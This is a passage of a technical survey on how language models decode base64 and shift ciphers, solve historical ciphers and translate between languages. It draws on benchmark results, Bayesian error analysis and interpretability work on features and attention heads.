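| Academic exam questions | 83.0 | 44.6 | 79.9 | 64.9 |
| Translation | 49.2 | 39.9 | 49.6 | 14.1 |
| Maths problems in several languages | 38.6 | 19.1 | 53.1 | 5.2 |
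| General-knowledge questions | 34.4 | 5.7 | 29.7 | 7.2 |

GPT-4 lost nothing on film reviews and reading comprehension but lost half its score on mathematics, and GPT-4o kept less than a tenth of its mathematics score. Part of the reason is probably that some tasks tolerate more decoding errors than others. A reader who gets one word in ten wrong can still tell whether a reviewer liked a film, but one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. Context also helps less with digits. A model that is unsure of one letter in "c?t sleeps" can guess it from the rest of the sentence, but nothing in "12? apples" shows whether the last digit is a 3 or a 4. The base64 encodings of "123" and "124" are "MTIz" and "MTI0", which differ only in the last character.

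I would not put the whole drop down to arithmetic, though.

The problems came in several languages, some of which may use scripts that take two or three bytes per character. Zhang and colleagues also did not report how accurately the models decoded the same problems when asked only to decode them, so the results do not separate misreading from miscalculation. General ability does not explain the differences between the two models either. GPT-4o was better at plain mathematics and much worse at encoded mathematics, yet it did better on encoded exam questions. Both models date from spring 2024, and current models would probably lose less accuracy on encoded problems.

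### A table of chunks or a general computation

A model might decode base64 in two obvious ways. It might have learned a large table of common chunks, such as "dGhl" for "the", "Y2F0" for "cat" and "IHRo" for a space followed by "th". Or it might have learned to compute the answer, which requires knowing each character's value, its position within the group and the rule for joining the bits.

Hartmann's argument favours the second. The web contains a great deal of base64, along with tutorials that show a text beside its encoded form. A model predicting missing pieces of these pages can either memorise every instance or learn the rule, and the rule is far more compact. (Hartmann describes training as filling in masked words, but the argument works equally well for next-token prediction.) But Hartmann compares the rule only with memorising whole strings. A table of chunks is also compact, and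 it helps early in training because a few thousand frequent chunks cover a large part of ordinary English.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about random strings. Three lowercase letters can form 26³ = 17,576 chunks. A model that had memorized all of them could decode any lowercase text whose words happened to line up with the groups. But base64 encodes a random string of 36 characters, drawn from capitals, lowercase letters and digits, in 12 groups. Only about 7 percent of such groups are entirely lowercase, so the chance that the memorized table covers all 12 is less than one in ten trillion. The accuracy of a model that computes the decoding should fall as the string gets longer, but not as the text gets more unusual. If it gets each group right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it decodes the whole string 54 percent of the time. At 99 percent per group,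 it succeeds 89 percent of the time.

*Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, found that small models can decode common words but not random strings, while larger models also decode random strings of up to medium length reasonably well. The small models behave roughly as if they were looking up chunks in a table. The larger ones must have a method that works on chunks they have rarely or never seen.

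The model may still be using a kind of table. Each decoded letter depends on eight bits taken from two base64 characters, so three tables of 256 entries, one for each position in a three-letter group, are enough to decode any base64 string. A feed-forward network could plausibly store these 768 associations, and whether to call that lookup or computation is mostly a matter of taste. Success on random strings shows that the model works with small pieces or can combine pieces freely, but not that it decodes by adding and dividing.

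A model could also use both methods, much as Llama-2-7b has two routes for copying an English word. It would look up familiar chunks in the table and use the slower, less reliable computation for the rest. Or it could decode some characters and guess the others from its knowledge of English. It would then do well on prose and badly on passwords, and its mistakes would often be real words, a tendency that is clearer with letter ciphers. Accuracy on ordinary text cannot distinguish these cases. A better test would be to place each of a set of rare but pronounceable words at all three offsets and check whether errors depend on the chunk's frequency or the letter's position.

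### Features that respond to base64

Accuracy is indirect evidence, so researchers have also looked inside models for parts that respond to base64. The best-known findings come from Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023), which examined a one-layer transformer. Its feed-forward network had 512 neurons, each a number the network computes at every token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. The neuron that best matched base64, for instance, also responded to program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

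Anthropic therefore described the neurons' activity in terms of features, which are patterns across many neurons. A method called dictionary learning finds features such that

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of 512 neuron activations at a token, b is a constant list, dᵢ is the pattern for feature *i*, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. The method pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero, so that a few active features account for the activations at each token. The researchers choose the total number of features, which can exceed the number of neurons.

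With 512 features, one responded to base64 strings in general. With about 4,000, there were three base64 features, including one active mainly on letters and another on single digits. One of the researchers, posting as thebasepoint (2023), explained that this split came from the tokenizer. If a "7" is its own token, the next token cannot be "8", because the tokenizer would have joined the two into "78". A single digit therefore carries information about what follows even when the string is random, and the digit feature lowered the probability of another digit.

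The third feature was active on some base64 strings and not on others, with no visible pattern. Brian Chen noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAg", the base64 encoding of three spaces. He then decoded all the examples on which the feature had fired. According to thebasepoint, every one came out as readable text, usually program code, where rows of spaces are common as indentation. The small model had learned to distinguish base64 that contains text from base64 that contains other data, which the researchers had not been looking for.

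A model can tell base64-encoded English from random base64 characters without decoding a single letter, so this ability isn't proof of decoding. In ASCII, the standard code for English text, the first bit of every byte is zero. Three of the 24 bits in each four-character group are therefore fixed, so, for example, the group can't begin with a digit or a letter from "g" to "z". A random group meets all three conditions one time in eight, and ten random groups in a row do so about once in a billion. Encoded text also repeats common sequences such as "ICAg", some of which have their own tokens. Simple statistics about which tokens occur near each other would be enough to tell the two kinds of string apart.

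The features' effects support the same conclusion. When a base64 feature was active, the model gave more probability to further base64 fragments such as "zc" or "Ct", predicting how the string would continue, as it was trained to do. Anthropic found a closely matching base64 feature in a second one-layer model, trained on the same data from a different random start, so the general feature doesn't depend on one particular training run. But a one-layer model is a poor guide to how a large model decodes base64, because it has no later layers that could use what the first layer has recognised.

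Similar features occur in larger models. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, lists one in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B that responds to sequences typical of base64, according to a description written by another language model. It also lists a feature in Gemma 2 27B with the automatic label "base64 encoding". This feature raises the logits of "encoder", "encoded", "6" and "Sixty", so it seems to concern base64 as a topic more than the contents of any string. Neither entry shows how a model gets from "Y2F0" to "cat".

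### What is known about the steps in between

Nobody appears to have published a circuit-level account of base64 decoding, which would identify the heads and feed-forward layers responsible and test their roles by patching and ablation. The closest work is a workshop paper by Gross, Kaya and colleagues, *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, but for base64 it mostly covers encoding English rather than decoding it.

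Gross and colleagues chose 15 common words, such as "water", "horse" and "machine", each a single token for the models. They wrote two prompts per word, one containing the word itself and the other a short definition of it. In both cases the model had to give the word in base64, with two or three solved examples and no reasoning before the answer. Only exact matches counted. GPT-5 got all 30 right, Gemma 2 9B got 16, Qwen 3 8B got 1 and Llama 3.1 8B got none. Llama 3.1 8B is also the model with the base64 feature in layer 11, so a model can recognise base64 and still be unable to write it.

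Gemma's score is the most informative of the four because the same model scored zero when it had to shift each letter by three places, a much simpler rule than base64. A model that had learned to manipulate letters in general should have found the shift easier. If Gemma had instead memorised the encoded forms of common words, it would do well on the words that often appear in base64, and it may well have seen "d2F0ZXI=" for "water".

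The logit lens gave a hint in the same direction. When Llama wrote "water" with digits in place of some letters, as "w4t3r", the English word appeared in the later-middle layers, then broke up into pieces, and only the last two layers produced the altered characters. When Gemma wrote base64, the first two characters of the code appeared without the English word or pieces of it showing up at any earlier stage, as would happen with a stored association. But the logit lens shows only what the final matrix can decode, so the word could have been present in another form. Gross and colleagues also looked only at prompts that the model had answered correctly.

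They report less about decoding. When the models turned a cipher back into English, the logit lens showed the whole word as one token, with no letter-by-letter spelling. It is unclear how much of this observation concerns base64. Every word on the list was a single token, so a correct answer would normally come out whole anyway.

It is therefore still unclear whether a model decodes while it reads or while it writes. It could work out "cat" as soon as it has read "GNhdC" and store the word in the hidden state at that position, where later attention heads can look it up by meaning. Or it could keep the encoded characters and decode them piece by piece as the output requires. When a model answers an encoded question directly, it must decode enough of the question to start its answer before it writes the first token, which suggests that it decodes while reading, at least in that case.

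Activation patching could show whether a model decodes a word while reading the base64 or keeps it in encoded form until writing the answer. The base64 form of "The dog sleeps." is "VGhlIGRvZyBzbGVlcHMu", which differs from that of "The cat sleeps." in only four characters. If the tokenizer splits both strings at the same places, an experimenter could copy the hidden states just after the changed characters from the "dog" run into the "cat" run, one layer at a time. If copying a middle-layer state at that one position made the model write "dog", the model would already have decoded the word by then. If the experimenter had to replace the states at all the changed characters, the model would still have been storing the word in encoded form.

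## Decoding letter-substitution ciphers

A shift cipher asks less of a decoder than base64 does. It replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet and leaves spaces and punctuation alone, so each letter of the answer depends on exactly one letter of the ciphertext. To decode it, a program numbers the letters from a = 0 to z = 25 and computes

p = (c − k) mod 26

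where c is the number of the encoded letter, k is the shift and p is the number of the original letter. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw". The letters f, d and w have the numbers 5, 3 and 22, and subtracting 3 gives 2, 0 and 19, which is "cat" again. The "mod 26" handles letters that run off the start of the alphabet, so "a" decodes to "x".

A program can shift letters by 12 as easily as by 13. A language model has to have learned the order of the alphabet, the spelling of its tokens, and either how to count or the 26 letter pairs for a particular shift. Most shifts are rare in its training text. The exceptions are rot13, a shift of 13 that people use to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers, and the shifts that tutorials tend to use, which are 1 and Julius Caesar's shift of 3.

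### Common shifts and likely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested how much this matters. They took 100 sentences from an online news service, encoded them with each of the 25 shifts and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. The prompt always named the shift and included a solved example. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Shift | "cat" becomes | GPT-4's accuracy |
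|---|---|---|
| 1 | dbu | 82% |
| 2 | ecv | 2% |
| 3 | fdw | 76% |
| 12 | omf | below 3% |
| 13 | png | 51% |

GPT-4's accuracy stayed below 3 percent on every shift except 1, 3 and 13, which were also the three most common in a large sample of web text. GPT-3.5 reached 21 percent on the shift of 13, known as rot13, and zero on all the others. A general counting procedure that can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2, so GPT-4 was evidently not using one. Tokenization was not the main obstacle, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9 percent of 1,000 single-token words. Frequency does not fully explain the results, because rot13 was by far the most common shift in the sample, yet GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of shifts.

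Accuracy also depended on how likely the message was. The researchers made a second set of sentences by replacing some words with less likely ones, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. In rot13, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the original sentences but only 13 percent of the shuffled ones, although the rule for each letter was the same.

GPT-4's mistakes suggest that this happens because it tends to write likely text rather than the text that was encoded. In another test, the researchers changed one word in each sentence to a similar but implausible one. Both models wrote the expected word more often than the encoded one. GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own" and "beige responsibility" into "big responsibility". With a shift of 10, GPT-4 could hardly decode anything and sometimes produced famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

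### Weighing the letters against expectations

McCoy and colleagues had predicted such errors from the way developers train these models. A model that learns to predict text learns which texts are likely, and this knowledge still affects its output when a task has only one right answer. Bayes' rule describes how the two kinds of information combine:

P(text | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | text) × P(text)

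The first factor on the right is the evidence from the encoded letters, and the second is how likely the text was before the model saw those letters. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every text but one, so the second has no effect on the result. If a model is unsure about the letters, several texts remain possible, and the second factor affects how likely each one is.

The sentence about the bridge can serve as an example. In rot13, "owl" is "bjy", while "own" would be "bja". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model reads each letter correctly 95 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 25 letters. Each particular wrong letter then has a probability of 0.05/25 = 0.002. The two words differ only in their last letter, so the ciphertext "bjy" favours "owl" by

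0.95 / 0.002 = 475 to 1

But suppose that "own" is 10,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". The odds then favor "own" by 10,000/475, or about 21 to 1, which gives it a probability of 95 percent. If the model reads 99.9 percent of letters correctly, the evidence for "owl" rises to about 25,000 to 1, and "owl" becomes more likely, with a probability of 71 percent.

The quotations are the extreme case, in which a model can work out almost nothing from the letters and falls back on text that is likely in any situation. Favoring likely text helps when the ciphertext contains a typing error, because the more likely word is usually the intended one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors resemble those of a system that calculates these two factors, not that models actually calculate them.

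### Writing out the letters one by one

In those tests, the models mostly had to give the answer at once. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, examined chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before answering. They asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter words one letter per line and then give the whole word. The words ranged from likely ones such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

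GPT-4's accuracy, which had been zero for most shifts, rose to an average of 32 percent. The model solved an equivalent puzzle with numbers in place of letters almost perfectly, so it could do the arithmetic.

Prabhakar and colleagues looked for three influences, each of which should leave a different pattern. If the probability of the answer matters, likely words should do better at every shift. If the model has memorised common shifts, accuracy should peak at 13. And if it counts through the alphabet and sometimes slips, accuracy should fall as the number of places grows. The largest count is 13, since a model can undo a shift of 25 by moving one place forward instead of 25 back. If each single move succeeds with probability q, the chance of decoding a seven-letter word correctly is

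q^(7 · min(k, 26 − k))

With q = 0.99, this gives 81 percent for a shift of 3, 43 percent for 12, 40 percent for 13 and 93 percent for 25.

GPT-4 showed all three patterns. Its accuracy fell between shifts of 1 and 12 and recovered towards 25, but it spiked at 13, where a model that only counts should do worst. It also decoded likely words much more accurately than nonsense. All three influences had significant effects when included in the same statistical model, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. Being able to count in both directions also caused mistakes. With a shift of 20, some letters came out as if the shift had been 6, which happens when a model moves six places back instead of six forward.

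The written letters and the final answer often disagreed. If GPT-4 had written S, T, A and Z, for example, it might still answer "STAY". These are its results for 100 words in each row:

| Words | Shift | All letters right | Final answer right | Right answer after wrong letters | Wrong answer after right letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 4 | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| Likely | 13 | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
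| Nonsense | 4 | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| Nonsense | 13 | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |

The letters GPT-4 wrote out were about as accurate for nonsense as for likely words. Nearly all of the difference arose in the last step, when it put the letters together. In that step it corrected many mistakes in likely words but often introduced errors into nonsense it had decoded correctly.

In rot13, 55 of the 70 correct answers for likely words came after GPT-4 had decoded letters incorrectly. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had a second, memorised route from the encoded word to the answer. GPT-4 also answered correctly after incorrect letters for 19 nonsense words in rot13, compared with one at a shift of 4. It is very unlikely to have memorised "xcbrouw" as a whole, so this route probably works with smaller pieces, such as letters or tokens.

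GPT-4 still needed to write out the letters. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell back to roughly the level of answering immediately. Mistakes in the solved example made little difference, so GPT-4 seems to have used the example mainly for its format.

### Later models

GPT-4o writes out the letters without being asked, at least when it decodes. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested it in December 2024 on 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. These are the shares it decoded without error:

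| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The familiar shift of 3 brought no advantage for nonsense, although with 25 texts the differences along that row are only one to three texts. Musawi and Lu think that GPT-4o may have memorised the encoded forms of common English words. That could explain the gap at a shift of 3, but it explains the gap at 6 less well, because words encoded with that shift are much rarer online. A preference for likely text explains the gap at all three shifts. *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark that also includes ciphers that rearrange letters, draws a similar conclusion from models' better results on text with a regular structure.

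Having a correct substitution table was also not enough for GPT-4o to encode and decode text reliably. In another version of the test, the model first had to write a table showing what each letter stands for. Nearly all of its tables were correct, but at a shift of 9 it got only 2 percent of the English texts right, counting encoding and decoding together.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, do much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their *Embers of Autoregression* tests with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this kind. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) reports 92 percent accuracy on the likeliest sentences and 47 percent on the least likely. On likely sentences, o1 handled a shift of 12 about as well as rot13 but used far more tokens. On less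 likely sentences, it was less accurate with a shift of 12 than with rot13. The additional reasoning reduced the effects of sentence likelihood and choice of shift but did not remove them.

Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested a range of models on all 25 shifts. With only a short description of the task, their scores were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
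| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 93.6% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98.4% |

More detailed instructions, which each model had generated from three sample questions, raised Llama 3.1 405B's score to 61.4 percent and GPT-4o's to 84.8 percent. The largest models improved more on rare shifts than on common ones, perhaps because the instructions explained what to do at the ends of the alphabet. Some errors remained. At a shift of 10, for example, GPT-4o still often confused the positions of "s" and "t". Chen and colleagues used only words from the most likely of Prabhakar's five groups, so o3-mini's near-perfect score does not show how well it decodes nonsense.

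By 2026, ordinary chatbots could recognise and decode rot13 without being told which cipher it was. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, the programmer Al Sweigart (2026) gave several of them a rot13 message that asked whether they understood it and told them to call the writer Christopher. Models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all did so, but a safety filter stopped the chat before Claude Opus 4.6 answered. DeepSeek's written reasoning combined calculation with recall. It worked out the first letter, P, by arithmetic (16 + 13 = 29 and 29 − 26 = 3, which is C), then listed the remaining letter pairs without calculating them. A model's written reasoning need not match what happens inside it, however. The test was also weak, because it used only one message in the best-known cipher.

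Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, found that models that translate a cipher accurately can still be worse at solving problems when they must write their reasoning in it.

### How models represent ciphers

Gross and colleagues compared ciphers with natural languages inside two small Llama models. For each of 16 languages and ten ciphers, they averaged the models' internal representations of 45 prompts and plotted the averages. The ciphers formed their own cluster. Some languages less common in training data, including Inupiaq, Kalaallisut and Amharic, were closer to the ciphers than German, French and Spanish were. They were particularly close to rot13.

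They then computed a steering vector by subtracting the average hidden state for English text from the average for the same text in rot13, and added it to Llama 3.1 8B's middle layers while the model answered questions. The model sometimes answered in rot13, as expected, but also in Swahili, Welsh, Somali and Greek. When the researchers built vectors from shifts of 7 and 21, the smaller Llama model often replied in rot13 or with a shift of 3. It seems to represent whether text is in a shift cipher more clearly than the size of the shift, and to default to familiar shifts.

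The vector may mean little more than "unlike English", since ciphertext and text in a rare language both tend to break into short, unusual sequences of tokens. This explanation is simpler than the alternative, that the model treats a cipher as another foreign language, which it might do because models share some representations across languages. Adding random strings of letters to the comparison would help to separate the two explanations. If the random strings landed in the same cluster, the cluster would have little to do with ciphers as such.

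### Finding an unknown rule

Someone who intercepts a message usually doesn't know the key. For a shift cipher this hardly matters, because a program can try all 25 shifts and check which one gives readable text. But very short messages can be ambiguous. The letters "ulyhu" decode to "river" with a shift of 3 and to "arena" with a shift of 20. Both are ordinary words, so without context the choice depends on which shift seems more likely in advance.

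Models do have such preferences. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, so a consistent preference had to come from the model. They treated the model's log-odds for each shift k, relative to a reference shift r, as a sum:

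log-odds = ln(θₖ / θᵣ) + evidence from the string + noise

Here θₖ is the probability the model gives to shift k before seeing the text. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, and the noise largely averages out, which leaves the preference. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single small shift, possibly because Caesar used a shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its preferences more widely and gave more weight to large shifts. A general bias toward certain numbers would produce similar results, so the preferences may not be specific to ciphers. A message of a few sentences contains enough evidence to outweigh them.

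A cipher that can replace each letter with any other has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, which is too many to try one by one. Historical ciphers are often harder still. In 1809 Napoleon's stepson Eugène de Beauharnais sent Marshal Marmont a coded letter about the positions of French and allied troops. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the letter contains about 1,300 signs of 155 different kinds. Common letters have several signs each, so a codebreaker can't find the sign for "e" just by looking for the most frequent one.

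In September 2026 the engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a low-resolution scan of the letter and a single prompt, and six hours later the model had deciphered the text. It transcribed the signs and found a table online by the historian Daniel Tant that explained 33 of the signs. Nobody had previously linked the table to this letter. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* reports that Astra found the rest of the key with its own program, which used simulated annealing. This method starts from a guessed key, makes small random changes and scores how much the resulting text resembles real language. It keeps changes that raise the score and, especially early on, some that lower it, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre key.

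Solving a cipher with an unknown rule is a different achievement from decoding rot13, because expectations about the text are the main way to tell a good key from a bad one. With rot13 the rule is known, so those expectations can only cause errors in a decoder that would otherwise read every letter correctly. Astra could also use a program to make the thousands of substitutions instead of carrying them out in its hidden states.

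Church told Live Science that there was essentially no chance of a wrong key producing coherent and historically consistent text. A rough calculation supports him. If every sign stood for one letter, there would be 26¹⁵⁵ possible keys, or about 2⁷²⁹. A random letter carries 4.7 bits and a letter of ordinary prose perhaps 1.5, so only about one in 2⁴¹⁶⁰ random strings of 1,300 letters would read as prose. A completely wrong key will therefore not produce readable text by luck. A key that is wrong about one rare sign still could, so individual letters or names may be mistaken. Napoleon's surviving instructions to his stepson about what to write are outside evidence for the content as a whole.

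Messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, fall between the two kinds of problem. The machine's workings are public, but its settings for a particular message may not be. Correio do Estado's *Parecia impossível desde 2005* reports that GPT-6 Astra built a simulation of the machine and, in two days, read a message that codebreakers had been unable to read since 2005. The cryptanalyst Jack Willis recovered another with Claude Opus 5 after giving it specific guidance, including a clue based on an officer's name. Seven Enigma messages remained unread, and the code of an eighth was still unbroken although its text was known.

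Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. He told AFP in October 2026 that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. He expects some of the others to stay unsolved for years because models have less related material to work from, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*.

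## Translating sentences between languages

A sentence usually has several correct translations, unlike an encoded message, which has one correct decoding. The French "Le chat dort sur le vieux canapé" can become "The cat sleeps on the old sofa" or "The cat is sleeping on the old couch", so a program can't check a translation letter by letter, as it can with rot13. Researchers therefore have to choose how to measure a translation before they can study how well models translate or which attention heads contribute, and some of their conclusions depend on that choice.

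### Scoring a translation

BLEU, a measure from 2002 that is still in wide use, compares a translation with a reference, usually the work of a human translator. It is based on the words and short sequences of words that the two have in common:

BLEU = 100 · BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of *n*-word sequences in the translation that also occur in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the translation. Without this penalty, a system could score well by writing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

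Suppose the reference is "The cat sleeps on the old sofa." Counting the full stop as a word, two possible translations score as follows:

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is sleeping on the old sofa. | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 2/6 | 51.3 |
| The cat sleeps on the old car. | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 70.7 |

The wrong translation gets the higher score because it differs from the reference in only one word. Over a test set of a thousand sentences, many of these scoring errors average out, so BLEU is still useful for rough comparisons. But it always penalises a good translation for using different words from the reference.

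Learned metrics are designed to avoid this. MetricX-24, for example, is a neural network built on the multilingual model mT5 and trained on human ratings of translations. It gives each translation an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better, and Lasnier and colleagues describe it as highly correlated with human judgments. It can learn to accept both "sleeps" and "is sleeping" here and to penalize confusing a car with a sofa.

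However, developers can also optimise for a learned metric, for example by having a system produce many candidate translations and output the one that scores highest on that metric. People may prefer a different candidate. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that choose translations this way.

### How well current models translate

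The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition on new texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the organisers added the other 24 from language models and online translation services. Professional annotators judged translations for about half of the 30 language pairs, usually by marking the errors in each translation and scoring it.

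The best system was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, which won in 14 language pairs. The human reference translations reached the winning cluster, the group of top entries with no reliable difference between them, in only 6 of 15 pairs. A reference is one person's version and may contain mistakes, so this doesn't mean that machines now translate better than the best translators. The results also confirmed the warning about metrics. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the leaders.

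The organisers had made the test harder than in earlier years. For news, social media and speech, they used a model to estimate, from the source text alone, how difficult each document was to translate, and kept the most difficult ones. Speech was the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts already contained errors. Literary texts were the easiest, although the English ones came from a single amateur story. Systems still had trouble with non-standard input, specialised terms and grammatical gender.

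For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) again announced human evaluation and added Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the entries with a language model as judge. Machine translations corrected by people ranked first on average, while translations that people wrote from scratch ranked in the middle, below strong general-purpose models such as GPT 5.5. The judge may have given higher scores for the extra polish or for staying close to the structure of the source. The paper leaves this question to the human evaluation. *REBEAL* (2026) argues that human references are no longer the best translations and that metrics don't detect this. If so, BLEU lowers a system's score whenever the system improves on the reference.

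These results mostly concern languages with a lot of text online. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, measured the open model Llama-3.1-8B on FLORES, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. With two examples in the prompt, its BLEU scores included:

| Language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 42.69 | 34.94 |
| Thai | 32.60 | 15.21 |
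| Xhosa | 16.84 | 1.39 |

The scores for translation into English are comparable because they all use the same English reference sentences. The scores for translation from English also reflect differences between the target languages. Xhosa often packs into one word what English spreads over several, so one wrong prefix can make the whole word count as wrong. Still, a score of 1.39 means that the model rarely got longer sequences of words right. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and the best current systems presumably score higher on all three languages.

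### Heads that set the task

To find out how models translate whole sentences, Lasnier and colleagues divided the task into two parts: writing in the right language, and writing something that means the same as the source. They built prompts from five translated sentences, with no instruction, followed by a sentence to translate. Then they spoiled the examples in one of two ways. With an invented sentence, the difference looks like this:

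| Prompt | Source in an example | Answer in the example | What the examples no longer show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | The cat sleeps. | Le chat dort. | |
| Mixed languages | The cat sleeps. | El gato duerme. | Which language to write |
| Mismatched sentences | The cat sleeps. | Il pleut à Lyon. | That the meanings should match |

In the mixed-language prompts, every answer is a correct translation, but into a language other than the target. In the mismatched prompts, every answer is in the target language but translates a different sentence. Lasnier and colleagues patched each head's average output from intact prompts into these corrupted prompts and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token rose.

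A sentence has many next tokens, so they also had to choose where to measure. They gave the model the first part of the correct translation and compared its predictions after intact and spoiled examples at every position. The measure of difference was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t))

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities of token *t* after the intact and the spoiled prompt. They patched at the position where D was largest. For the larger models this made little difference, because the first word of the answer usually identified the same leading heads.

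The experiments covered 20 translation directions, to and from English for ten other languages, and used models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In each direction, only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1 percent of the total, stood out, and they were largely the same across languages. Lasnier and colleagues call the heads that restored the language "language heads" and those that restored the match in meaning "translation heads".

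The two groups were mostly separate. For the top 5 percent of each, the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of heads in either group, was 0.13. If each group has *n* heads and *k* of them are in both, then

k / (2n − k) = 0.13, so k ≈ 0.23n

Nearly a quarter of the heads in each group also belonged to the other. Two randomly chosen groups would have shared about 5 percent, so some heads probably contribute to both parts of the task.

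Lasnier and colleagues used steering to test whether these heads were sufficient. They gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence with no examples or instruction, and added the average outputs of about 1 percent of heads from each group while it wrote. The translations were about as good as those the model produced when told which languages to use. Adding the outputs of only one group gave much worse translations.

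When the model translated out of English, ablating the top 1 percent of language heads left it unable to keep to the target language, and it often switched languages in the middle of a sentence. Ablating the translation heads made its output worse more gradually, and it sometimes repeated the source and sometimes translated badly. When the model translated into English, it kept writing in English after either ablation, but quality fell far more without the translation heads than without the language heads. The model seems to write in English unless the language heads steer it towards another language.

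A vector from the translation heads, averaged over one language pair, could usually replace the vector for another pair, except for pairs involving Wolof, which the model translates poorly. Lasnier and colleagues also converted the outputs of the strongest language head in a smaller Gemma model into tokens. The tokens for French included "Quebec" and "France", and those for Swahili included "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The outputs of the strongest translation head gave tokens in a mixture of scripts with no obvious theme.

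The translation heads found in this way supply something closer to an instruction to write a sentence with the same meaning, much like the function vectors that set tasks for single words. The inserted vectors are averages over many prompts with different sentences, so they cannot contain one particular source sentence. Both kinds of spoiled prompt also left the sentence to be translated intact, so the heads need not carry its meaning. The model still has to get that from the source sentence.

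### Heads that align words

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, looked for heads that point to the relevant part of the source. When a model is about to write *dort*, such a head should attend to "sleeps". The score for a head, which Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, describe and reuse, is the share of output tokens for which its strongest attention falls on the right source token:

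score = correct peaks / output tokens with a known source token

If 20 tokens in a translation have a known source and a head picks the right source for 8 of them, the head scores 0.4. Liu and colleagues found a few high-scoring heads in every model they studied, and these were largely the same across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

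Lasnier and colleagues found no overlap between the alignment heads of a small Qwen model and their own two groups of heads. They attribute this to the different aims of the two methods. An alignment head has to attend to a different word at each step, and averaging its output over many sentences removes most of that information, so a method based on such averages is likely to miss such heads. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of translation between Chinese and English, makes a similar division between "source heads", which attend to the text to be translated, and "indicator heads", which attend to language names and colons.

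Alignment heads, like induction heads, attend to the place in the prompt that contains what the model should write next. But an induction head always attends to the token right after its match, which does not work when word order changes. To translate "the black cat" as *le chat noir*, a model that has written *le* must skip "black" and attend to "cat", then go back to "black" for *noir*. An alignment head must therefore use information about what French grammar requires next.

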